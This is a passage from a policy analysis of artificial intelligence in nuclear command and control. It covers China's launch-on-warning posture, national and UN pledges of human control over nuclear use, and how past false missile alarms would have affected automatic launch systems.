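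The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the first figure from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. American forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. It then expected the number to double within a decade, but by its own estimates the stockpile roughly tripled in four years. Comparing the Pentagon's annual reports can also mislead. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the 2025 edition concentrates on new information instead of repeating older judgements, so a claim missing from it may still stand.

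Hidden submarines could reduce the need to launch on warning. China has six ballistic-missile submarines, though they are noisy by American and Russian standards. The Pentagon has described their patrols since 2021 as "near-continuous", but satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port, four at their base on Hainan island and two at a shipyard. In July 2026 one of the submarines apparently fired a test missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific.

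If the submarines do carry warheads, the commission has released weapons from storage to crews it may struggle to contact. It would need links good enough to deliver an order and controls that stop a crew from launching without one. Kristensen and colleagues presume that China is working on both. In 2025 state television showed a sailor promising that his unit would fire "without hesitation" on receiving a launch order. He was describing a launch that people would order and carry out, although the footage is weak evidence about the equipment on board.

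A Chinese account of a November 2021 exercise comes closer to showing launch on warning in practice. Umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. The account does not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles. The Pentagon also reports that the Rocket Force regularly practises launching on warning.

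Kristensen and colleagues do not think all this proves a change of policy. China has kept some missiles in silos since the early 1980s, and it could use the new silos and sensors to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without doing so on warning alone. They do find it reasonable to assume that China wants a posture like those of the United States and Russia. The Pentagon's case is strong on capability, since a state would need warning sensors and silos full of quick-firing missiles to launch on warning, but images and exercises can't show whether Xi would choose to do it.

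### Why less time creates demand for software

A Chinese leader who wanted to launch before incoming warheads landed would face the same kind of deadline as an American president. The Department of Defense says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Radars can confirm the alert only once the missile comes within range.

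For illustration, suppose that a missile takes 30 minutes to reach China and that radar can first detect it 4,000 kilometres away. At seven kilometres a second, the warhead covers that distance in about nine and a half minutes, so the radar confirms the attack roughly 20 minutes after launch. Suppose also that sending the order and launching take five minutes.

| | Leader acts on the satellites alone | Leader waits for the radar |
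|---|---|---|
| Warning reaches the command centre | Minute 4 | Between minutes 20 and 21 |
| Latest moment to decide | Minute 25 | Minute 25 |
| Time for the decision | 21 minutes | Between 4 and 5 minutes |

A leader who waits for radar to confirm a satellite warning gains a second, independent source but loses most of his time to decide. Software that could reliably tell a real launch from a false alarm in the satellite data would make him more willing to decide without the radar. Software could also save minutes by sorting the data before officers look at it. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time and increase the demand for such software.

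All this calls for faster detection and assessment, but it does not require a machine to issue the commission's formal order. The United States has long kept the option of launching on warning while leaving the decision to its president. Evidence that China had automated launch would have to be more direct, such as a document or a witness describing equipment that could send the order without a person.

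The choice of software could still affect whether a person gives that order. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that reliance on AI may increase both false alarms and missed attacks, and that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may push states to adopt more AI. Lora Saalman, a co-author, wrote about this fear and China's nuclear posture in 2018. A state that worries most about a missed attack would want its software to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, and would have to accept more false alarms.

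Identifying a missile's warhead would also be harder for the software than detecting the missile. The heat of a rocket motor does not reveal what kind of warhead the rocket carries, so a program could be right about the launch and the target and still leave Xi unsure whether the attack was nuclear. Chinese officials have said in private that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

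### What Chinese writers say about AI

Official Chinese texts promote military AI but reveal little about its place in nuclear command. At the 2022 party congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (Yuan 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). The armed forces call the wider change "intelligentisation" and treat it as a main part of the modernisation they want to achieve by 2035. In 2024, Beijing joined Washington in stating that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement.

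Chinese journals and newspapers go into more detail. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* surveys articles by civilian scholars, military academics and contributors to PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. Opinion articles in PLA Daily may have official approval, but they are not doctrine.

Some of these writers want AI for much the same reasons as General Cotton. They fear that commanders would receive more information in a crisis than they could process, and expect software to screen it quickly and separate false warnings from real ones, giving leaders more time. A 2021 article in the Journal of Intelligence also described AI that would suggest possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. None of the uses that China Brief describes would let software order a launch.

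Other writers stress the risks. One argues, as AI Frontiers does, that there are too few relevant data to train a reliable model. Another, in PLA Daily in 2021, warned that an enemy who knew how a model weighed information could hide some facts and expose others to produce a false conclusion. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology feared that AI-assisted cyber attacks could paralyse nuclear systems before anyone identified the attacker. They thought the pressure to use nuclear weapons would be especially great in a country that launched on warning. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist whom Su and colleagues cite, said in 2025 that leaders might doubt an opaque system's decisions in an emergency, when they would have the least time to check them.

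According to Yuan, AI's effect on the use of nuclear weapons may depend on how much control humans keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how much AI favours attack over defence. A program that interpreted data from both the new satellites and the radars would be such a point of failure, as it would in the American system.

Much of the Chinese literature is about American AI. Yuan describes a fear that American surveillance could find China's launchers and submarines and guide precise strikes against them. The New Republic saw the same danger in American plans to stop missiles before launch. Chinese experts disagree about how serious the danger is. Some warn that swarms of drones could destroy missiles and command posts, while others reply that drones with conventional explosives could not break open hardened silos and would struggle to find launchers in mountain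 caves. The more alarmed writers give China a reason to want faster warning, but their articles do not show that the Rocket Force has bought faster warning systems.

The weight such articles deserve depends on what their writers know. If Zhao is right that many experts are uninformed, an article by a university researcher may show only which ideas are circulating. China Brief says its own survey is of limited use for predicting what China will do. Articles by serving officers deserve somewhat more weight, but they too can be arguments for a policy that nobody has adopted.

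In China, the term "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, according to Su and colleagues. A Chinese proposal to put AI into that system may therefore be narrower than it sounds in English translation.

More study has not settled the matter. *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* (Kania, 2020) looked for early signs that China was using AI for nuclear warning and decision support, and had to combine them with uses China might choose in future. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su, 2023) collected and annotated a growing Chinese literature on the subject. Yet SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still calls the extent of AI in nuclear command worldwide an area of growing uncertainty.

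### The removal of senior commanders

Xi's campaign against corruption has removed several of the people who would help give or carry out a nuclear order. In July 2023 the Rocket Force lost both its commander and its political commissar, who enforces party control. Their replacements came from the navy and the air force. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, lost his post that October. In November 2024 China announced that it had suspended Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the Central Military Commission's political work, and in March 2025 the authorities reportedly detained He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. According to the Department of Defense, eight of the 42 military members chosen for the party's Central Committee in 2022 had lost their places or come under investigation.

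Official announcements confirm some of these removals, but the department inferred others, including He Weidong's, from press reports and missed public appearances. Its list ends in May 2025, so it does not show who sits on the commission now or who would act if Xi could not.

The department concludes that the removals have reduced the leadership's confidence in its senior officers, but finds the effect on readiness hard to measure. Kristensen and colleagues infer that Xi is unlikely to hand nuclear warheads to the military under normal circumstances. Their inference is persuasive, and a leader who distrusts his commanders has good reason to keep the warheads locked away. But it conflicts with the Pentagon's view that the silos are meant for launch on warning, which requires warheads to be on the missiles before an alarm comes.

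Distrust could also make a leader more interested in automation, since a machine cannot take bribes or join a plot. No public evidence suggests that Xi has drawn this conclusion. Centralising the chain of command further, so that fewer people could release a warhead, would serve the same purpose at less risk to him.

Corruption has affected the equipment as well as the officers. American intelligence reports in early 2024 described silo lids that did not open properly. That April and May, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos in the Yumen field, which Kristensen and colleagues link to repairs. In March 2024 He Weidong himself criticised poor equipment and false reports to the commission's leaders. If suppliers could sell the Rocket Force faulty lids, they might also exaggerate the reliability of warning software, which is harder to check because nobody can test it against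 a real nuclear attack.

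## What governments have promised about human control

All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association lists similar statements by India and Pakistan. In October 2025, Su and colleagues counted Russia, India, Israel and North Korea among the states with no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, but Russia and India have since stated one.

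The promises are worded differently and so rule out different uses of software. In January 2021 an American commission on AI recommended that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". That covers the decision to launch, but not the warning that might lead a president to authorise a strike or the steps that carry out the order.

### American policy

The United States, Britain and France made a broader promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for the NPT review conference. They committed to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions about nuclear use. This wording covers the warnings and advice behind a decision as well as the order and the launch. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy, adopted the wording that October and added the phrase "in the loop". General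 Cotton repeated it to the Senate in 2025.

A posture review is executive policy, so a later president can replace it without asking Congress. The Trump administration nevertheless kept the promise after the presidency changed parties. In May 2026 it told the next NPT conference that it would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

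The 2026 wording may be stricter in one way, because "in all cases" leaves no exception for an emergency, such as the loss of contact with the president. It may also be looser, because it drops "all actions critical to". The 2022 version required a person at every critical action, although officials could decide that a particular step was not critical. Under the 2026 version, one person somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough. The drafters may simply have wanted a shorter sentence.

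The Biden administration also issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Su and colleagues note that it called for rapid, systematic tests of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear risks. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the actions that the posture review had covered. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the framework was a separate document, and it is unclear whether it still binds agencies. The 2026 report restates the nuclear promise, so the promise no longer depends on the framework.

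### What Congress has put into law

Only one of the American texts is a law. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the rule requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. A president cannot repeal it without Congress. But it is a statement of policy worded with "should", and its clause on human action does not bar the Pentagon from building any specific system.

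The clause is also narrower than the executive's own promise, because it covers the execution of the president's decisions but not the information the president receives. It applies only to AI, so a rule-based trigger, as Perimeter seems to be, would arguably fall outside it.

A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have barred the government from spending money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. A spending ban is easier to enforce than a statement of policy, because officials can tell whether they have broken it. The bill lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

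Congress seems to have passed nothing stronger since section 1638. When the Arms Control Association reviewed its list of pledges in July 2026, it still gave that section as Congress's position and mentioned no later defence act. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

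### Russia and China

In May 2024 Paul Dean, then an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French declarations, The News International reported. Both countries have since made their own statements in looser terms.

Russia made its first promise about human control in a December 2024 comment to the United Nations on military AI in general. It called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. Russia also opposed writing "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements, because international law does not define them. That is a fair complaint, but international law does not define Russia's own phrase, "human control", either.

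In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. The English is an unofficial machine translation, so the exact wording may not be reliable. A "decisive" role for people still leaves room for a great deal of automation. Russia also describes only what it does now and makes no promise about what it will or will not build. An officer in Perimeter's bunker who could refuse to launch would fit the description fairly well, except that the leaders meant to oversee him would be dead or out of reach.

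China made its clearest statement in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is political and covers only that decision.

Two months earlier, a summit in Seoul on military AI had endorsed the broader "informing and executing" formula. About 60 countries signed, but the United States, Britain and France were the only permanent members of the UN Security Council to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). China has accepted the narrow promise but not the broad one, though it may have stayed out for other reasons, since the Seoul text covered military AI as a whole.

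China's November 2025 white paper on arms control says it is essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all "relevant weapons systems" stay under human control, to prevent "unauthorized actions". Requiring human responsibility is weaker than requiring human approval, because a state can hold a person responsible afterwards for what a machine did. The aim of preventing "unauthorized actions" would not rule out a launch that the Central Military Commission had arranged in advance.

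| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Executive policy | All critical actions in informing and executing the president's decision |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Law, in the form of a policy statement | Execution of the president's decision |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Executive policy | Informing and executing the president's decision |
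| Russian comment to the UN, 2024 | Political statement | Weapons that use AI, and the decision to use force |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Political statement | The "field of nuclear weapons", with no definition |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Joint political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | National policy statement | "Relevant" weapons systems |

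### Testing the wording on three systems

Suppose a state built three systems. The first merges satellite and radar data into a single picture, which an officer has 30 seconds to confirm before the president sees it. The second compares strike options and recommends one to the president, who approves it. The third is a conditional trigger like Perimeter, which checks for nuclear explosions and dead communication lines before a launch order can go out. The table includes two versions of the trigger because designers' accounts leave some doubt about how much freedom the duty officers would have.

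"Permits" means the wording gives no clear ground for objection, and "leaves open" means a reasonable reader could argue either way. These labels are interpretations, since no government has publicly applied its own text to such cases. The table also includes UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025.

| Text | Merged warning data | Recommended option | Trigger with an officer who can refuse | Trigger with nobody in the bunker |
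|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 and 2026 | Permits, if a person takes part | Permits, if staff take part | Leaves open | Forbids |
| Section 1638 | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids, if it uses AI |
| Russia, 2024 | Permits | Permits | Permits | Leaves open |
| Russia, 2026 | Leaves open | Permits | Permits | Leaves open |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Permits | Permits | Permits | Leaves open |
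| China, 2025 | Leaves open | Permits | Permits | Leaves open |
| Resolution 80/23 | Permits, under human control and oversight | Permits, under human control and oversight | Leaves open | Forbids |

No text clearly forbids software from merging data from several sensors into a single warning picture. American policy requires a human in the process of informing the president, and an officer who has 30 seconds to review the picture meets that requirement. The policy does not require that he see each sensor's data separately or have enough time to find a mistake, so the United States would still be keeping its promise if he approved every picture the software produced.

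The recommended option is easier to reconcile with promises of human control, because the president approves it. American policy might still rule out a system that advised him with nobody else involved, since it would be odd to count the person the software informs as the human who checks that information. But an official could argue that any human is enough, and the policy doesn't settle the point. The other national texts don't address it.

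A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Biden–Xi statement does, may not rule out a fully automatic trigger. A leader could claim that he decided to retaliate under certain conditions when he switched it on, and that the machine only carried out his decision. That claim is at least arguable, though most people would probably find it evasive. A promise that also covers carrying out the decision would rule out the trigger, because no person would act between the moment the conditions were met and the launch.

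It is unclear how even American policy would apply to a trigger with an officer in the bunker. The officer would be a human in the loop for execution, but his information would come only from instruments. The policy also refers to the president's decisions, and such a trigger is meant to work when the president can no longer make one.

Existing promises guard most strongly against a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, an idea the Soviet high command rejected even when it feared a strike that would wipe out the country's leadership. They do much less to limit warning and planning software, which the United States is already developing.

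### The General Assembly's demand

According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands that states maintain "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems until they eliminate the weapons.

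The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to affirm that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should then voluntarily tell other states how they are doing this, without harming their own security. The resolution does not ban AI from these systems. Its demand applies to the whole command system, whether or not it contains AI, so it would also cover an automatic trigger built on simple rules.

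The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The committee vote in November was nearly the same, at 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

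A commentary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sets out the reasons the governments gave. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. The resolution does leave these out, mentioning benefits only for disarmament and its verification. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, but it abstained. Pakistan complained that the text left out dangers beyond the command system and overlooked differences in how much each state discloses.

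These votes do not show that the governments reject human control. All three Western governments voted against the resolution even though it approvingly quotes the British and French promise on "informing and executing" and the American statement with China. The resolution also asked them to publish an account of how they put the principle into practice, which they had not promised to do. RSIS suspects that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a resolution that is not legally binding. No government gave that reason, but it would explain why they opposed a text so close to their own.

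The United States objected more harshly to a different resolution, on military AI in general. Explaining its vote, the US delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

Russia's preference for talks among the nuclear states would be more convincing if those talks had been taking place. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that the five recognised nuclear powers had sponsored an expert dialogue on nuclear risks since 2009, but that it left out AI. The five may now be discussing AI. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* cites the Arms Control Association as reporting that they are holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and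 outsiders would learn little from closed talks anyway.

Supporters of the resolution also interpret it differently. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for "total and uncompromised human control". Taken literally, that would rule out much of the automation nuclear states have used since the Cold War, but the resolution does not go that far.

The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session. On 19 October India told that session that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans" and acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions". News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) covers the statement but does not report a vote on a follow-up text, and there is no public sign of one. India's principle, like the Biden–Xi statement, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

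In December 2026, 75 countries at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Since September 2026 the United States and China have had a channel where they could discuss nuclear launch. After Trump and Xi met at the White House, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI, with another exchange due by November, and a line of communication for AI incidents. China promised further dialogue and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments'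 accounts and notes that the arrangement includes no way to enforce or verify it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

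A nuclear strike would surely count as a major military operation, so the understanding as Bessent described it covers one, though he did not name nuclear launch in that statement. Being "involved" is also a weaker condition than controlling or deciding. The officer with 30 seconds to confirm a warning would be involved, and so would a leader who had switched on an automatic trigger the day before.

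VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's news agency, which reported only that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". The only detailed account therefore comes from one American official's television interview. It may be accurate, but China could deny most of it without contradicting anything it has published.

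The talks may have gone further. Frudd reported that Bessent also said the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons, though Bessent seems to have listed them as a separate topic. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, described American, Russian and Chinese talks around the same summit that aimed at an agreement on human control over nuclear use. No text has come out of them. The Biden–Xi sentence of 2024 remains the clearest joint written statement by the American and Chinese governments on AI and a nuclear launch.

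The incident channel could matter sooner. In September, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported that experts in a US–China dialogue that feeds into official discussions had asked both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Such interference could leave leaders minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that word of such an incident should reach both leaders quickly.

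Such a channel would address unauthorised access, which the pledges do not cover, but it would have to work fast. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Neither step seems likely to be quick, and a military command might be much slower than a company to admit that something had gone wrong.

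### Promises that nobody can check

One of critics' two main complaints about the pledges is that the terms have no agreed meaning. Su and colleagues found that states had not fully explained which actions critical to "informing and executing" must stay under human control. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear states on how to apply or enforce the principle. The Shenzhen understanding has the same gap. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that the governments have not explained which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough.

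Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They could do so without breaking any promise of human control.

The other complaint is that nobody can verify compliance. Under the old arms treaties, each side could count the other's missiles and silos, partly from space. Software is hidden from satellites and hard to check even on site. Its owner could also install a different program after the inspectors left.

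Physical safeguards might be easier to inspect than software. Pravda.Ru lists some that experts have proposed, including launch systems with no connection to the networks that run AI, one-way data links, and two-key mechanical locks. But a state that allowed inspections would have to show a rival where its command equipment is and how it connects, which could help that rival plan a decapitation strike. Inspecting one command post also cannot prove that there isn't another. The Soviet Union hid Perimeter even from its own chief arms negotiator, so a diplomat could promise human control in good faith and be wrong.

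Defenders of the pledges mostly accept all this but argue that a vague promise is a usable start. RSIS calls resolution 80/23 a stepping stone because it gives states a common reference and a place to discuss what control and oversight should mean. War on the Rocks suggests judging the US–China talks as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other) rather than as arms control. Chris McGuire, who opposes giving AI any part in the launch decision, also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

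The wider state of arms control is a reason to take modest steps. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and that year's NPT conference ended without an agreed document, so the promises of human control in the national reports were never adopted jointly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) still suggests that agreements covering AI and nuclear weapons together may have better prospects than agreements on either one alone.

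The record since 2022 gives the defenders some support. Three governments made the promise that year, China joined the United States in a version of it in 2024, and Russia and India had adopted their own by 2026. The American promise carried over from a Democratic administration to a Republican one. But the later versions promise less. The first three governments covered both the information behind a decision and its execution, while the versions that China and India accepted cover the decision itself, and Russia's gives people a "decisive role". Governments may have been able to agree on the weaker wording because it required so little of them.

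A vague promise can still have some effect inside a government. An officer or official who objected to an automatic trigger could cite it, and a leader who wanted one would have to explain why his predecessors' promise did not apply. That might be a real obstacle in a democracy, but it would be a smaller one in Russia or China, where the project could stay secret and few people could safely object.

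Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Part of that work would require no inspections. A government could state, without revealing any code, whether an officer must see the satellite and radar data separately before the president hears of an attack, and whether software may recommend a strike option directly to the president. Other states could not verify these statements, but they would know what the government had promised. No pledge published so far specifies either rule.

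## False alarms and what an automatic launch system would have done

The pledges leave states free to let software judge whether an attack is under way. Declassified American records describe several past false alarms almost minute by minute, which allows a rough test of how such software would have responded. Suppose a machine had been set to launch whenever infrared satellites and radars both indicated an attack. No state has publicly adopted such a rule, but American officers look for agreement between the two types of sensor before they believe a warning.

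False indications are routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US Senators Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might threaten North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

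### The simulated attack of November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 ballistic missiles. The attack was a test scenario that had reached the live warning display.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a top secret memo, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines alone, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors, and officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight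 minutes, perhaps because it measures the time until NORAD's formal assessment.

In the meantime ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Popular accounts say that nuclear forces also went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) says both forces were on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies the same. The telegram was meant to reassure, but Brown was writing privately to the president and admitted other mistakes, so his version is more credible. The popular accounts may include details from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

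The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that they could not reproduce the exact failure. The usual explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, is also too simple.

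A machine that took its data directly from the satellites and radars would not have launched, but one that read NORAD's display probably would have. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the simulation on the display had every sign of an all-out attack. A machine-learning program trained largely on simulated attacks might be especially likely to mistake a stray simulation for a real attack.

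### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. Brown described what followed in another memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). In less than two minutes, the command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen later showed 2,020 missiles, labelled as data from the radars that watch for intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

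The fault was in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. No sensor had detected anything, and NORAD's own screen showed no attack. To test the lines, the device constantly sent messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a bad chip changed some zeros to twos. Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from one post to the next. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display.

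Engineers then installed software to detect the fault if it recurred. It recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The new software did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. GAO, the congressional audit office, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right if GAO meant precautions such as launching bombers, which could still turn back. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, assured the secretary of state that there was no serious risk of a mistaken launch, because the computer was only a burglar alarm and had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. An automatic launch system would give the computer a direct role in that decision.

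The two-sensor rule would not have been met in June either if the program had taken its data directly from the sensors, but it might have been if the program had relied on NORAD's messages. Strategic Air Command received one false count of submarine missiles and another labelled as radar data, both from the same broken device. A program that treated them as independent reports could have concluded that two sensors agreed.

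The best-known story about these alarms may date from either 1979 or 1980. Robert Gates, the former CIA director, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. The 2,200 figure fits June slightly better, because the faulty chip produced twos.

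### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported the launch of one American Minuteman missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, decided that the alarm was false. He took less than five minutes, according to *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a post on the community blog Daily Kos and a weaker source than the American memos. Petrov recalled being told that a real attack would be massive, and five missiles seemed far too few. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* adds that ground radars showed no sign of an attack.

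The satellite, Cosmos 1382, had mistaken sunlight for rocket exhaust. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* gives a partly speculative explanation: clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* suggests that Petrov may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. He did well, but he had no power to launch anything. Roggeveen criticises a documentary for implying that Petrov's report would have triggered a counter-strike, when the decision lay with Soviet leaders. Chatham House says the alarm could have led to a preliminary command, but in Podvig's reconstruction the leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions before launching, and a false alarm would not have been followed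 by any.

Nobody knows how the leaders would have reacted to the news. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike that year. Even without a launch, a preliminary command or a higher alert that American intelligence might have noticed would have been dangerous.

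In the 1983 Petrov incident, an automatic system that required both satellites and radar to detect an attack would not have launched, because radar never confirmed the satellite's report. A system that relied on satellites alone would have launched, and a state that wanted to respond quickly might well prefer one, since radar detects missiles minutes later than satellites do. Petrov's reasoning would be easy to program as a rule to ignore any attack of five missiles or fewer. But that rule would have treated the hundreds of missiles that falsely appeared on screens in November 1979 as a real attack. It would also ignore a real decapitation strike by a few missiles.

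### Real rockets, including the Norwegian one of 1995

Real rockets set off some alarms. Russia went on high alert in 1995 after radar detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the Northern Lights, according to a summary held by the National Security Archive that cites the television programme Frontline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists the episode under the title "When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase". If President Yeltsin did reach for it, a launch still required two separate commands. Without a declassified log like the American ones, it is hard to tell how long the alarm lasted or how seriously he considered retaliating.

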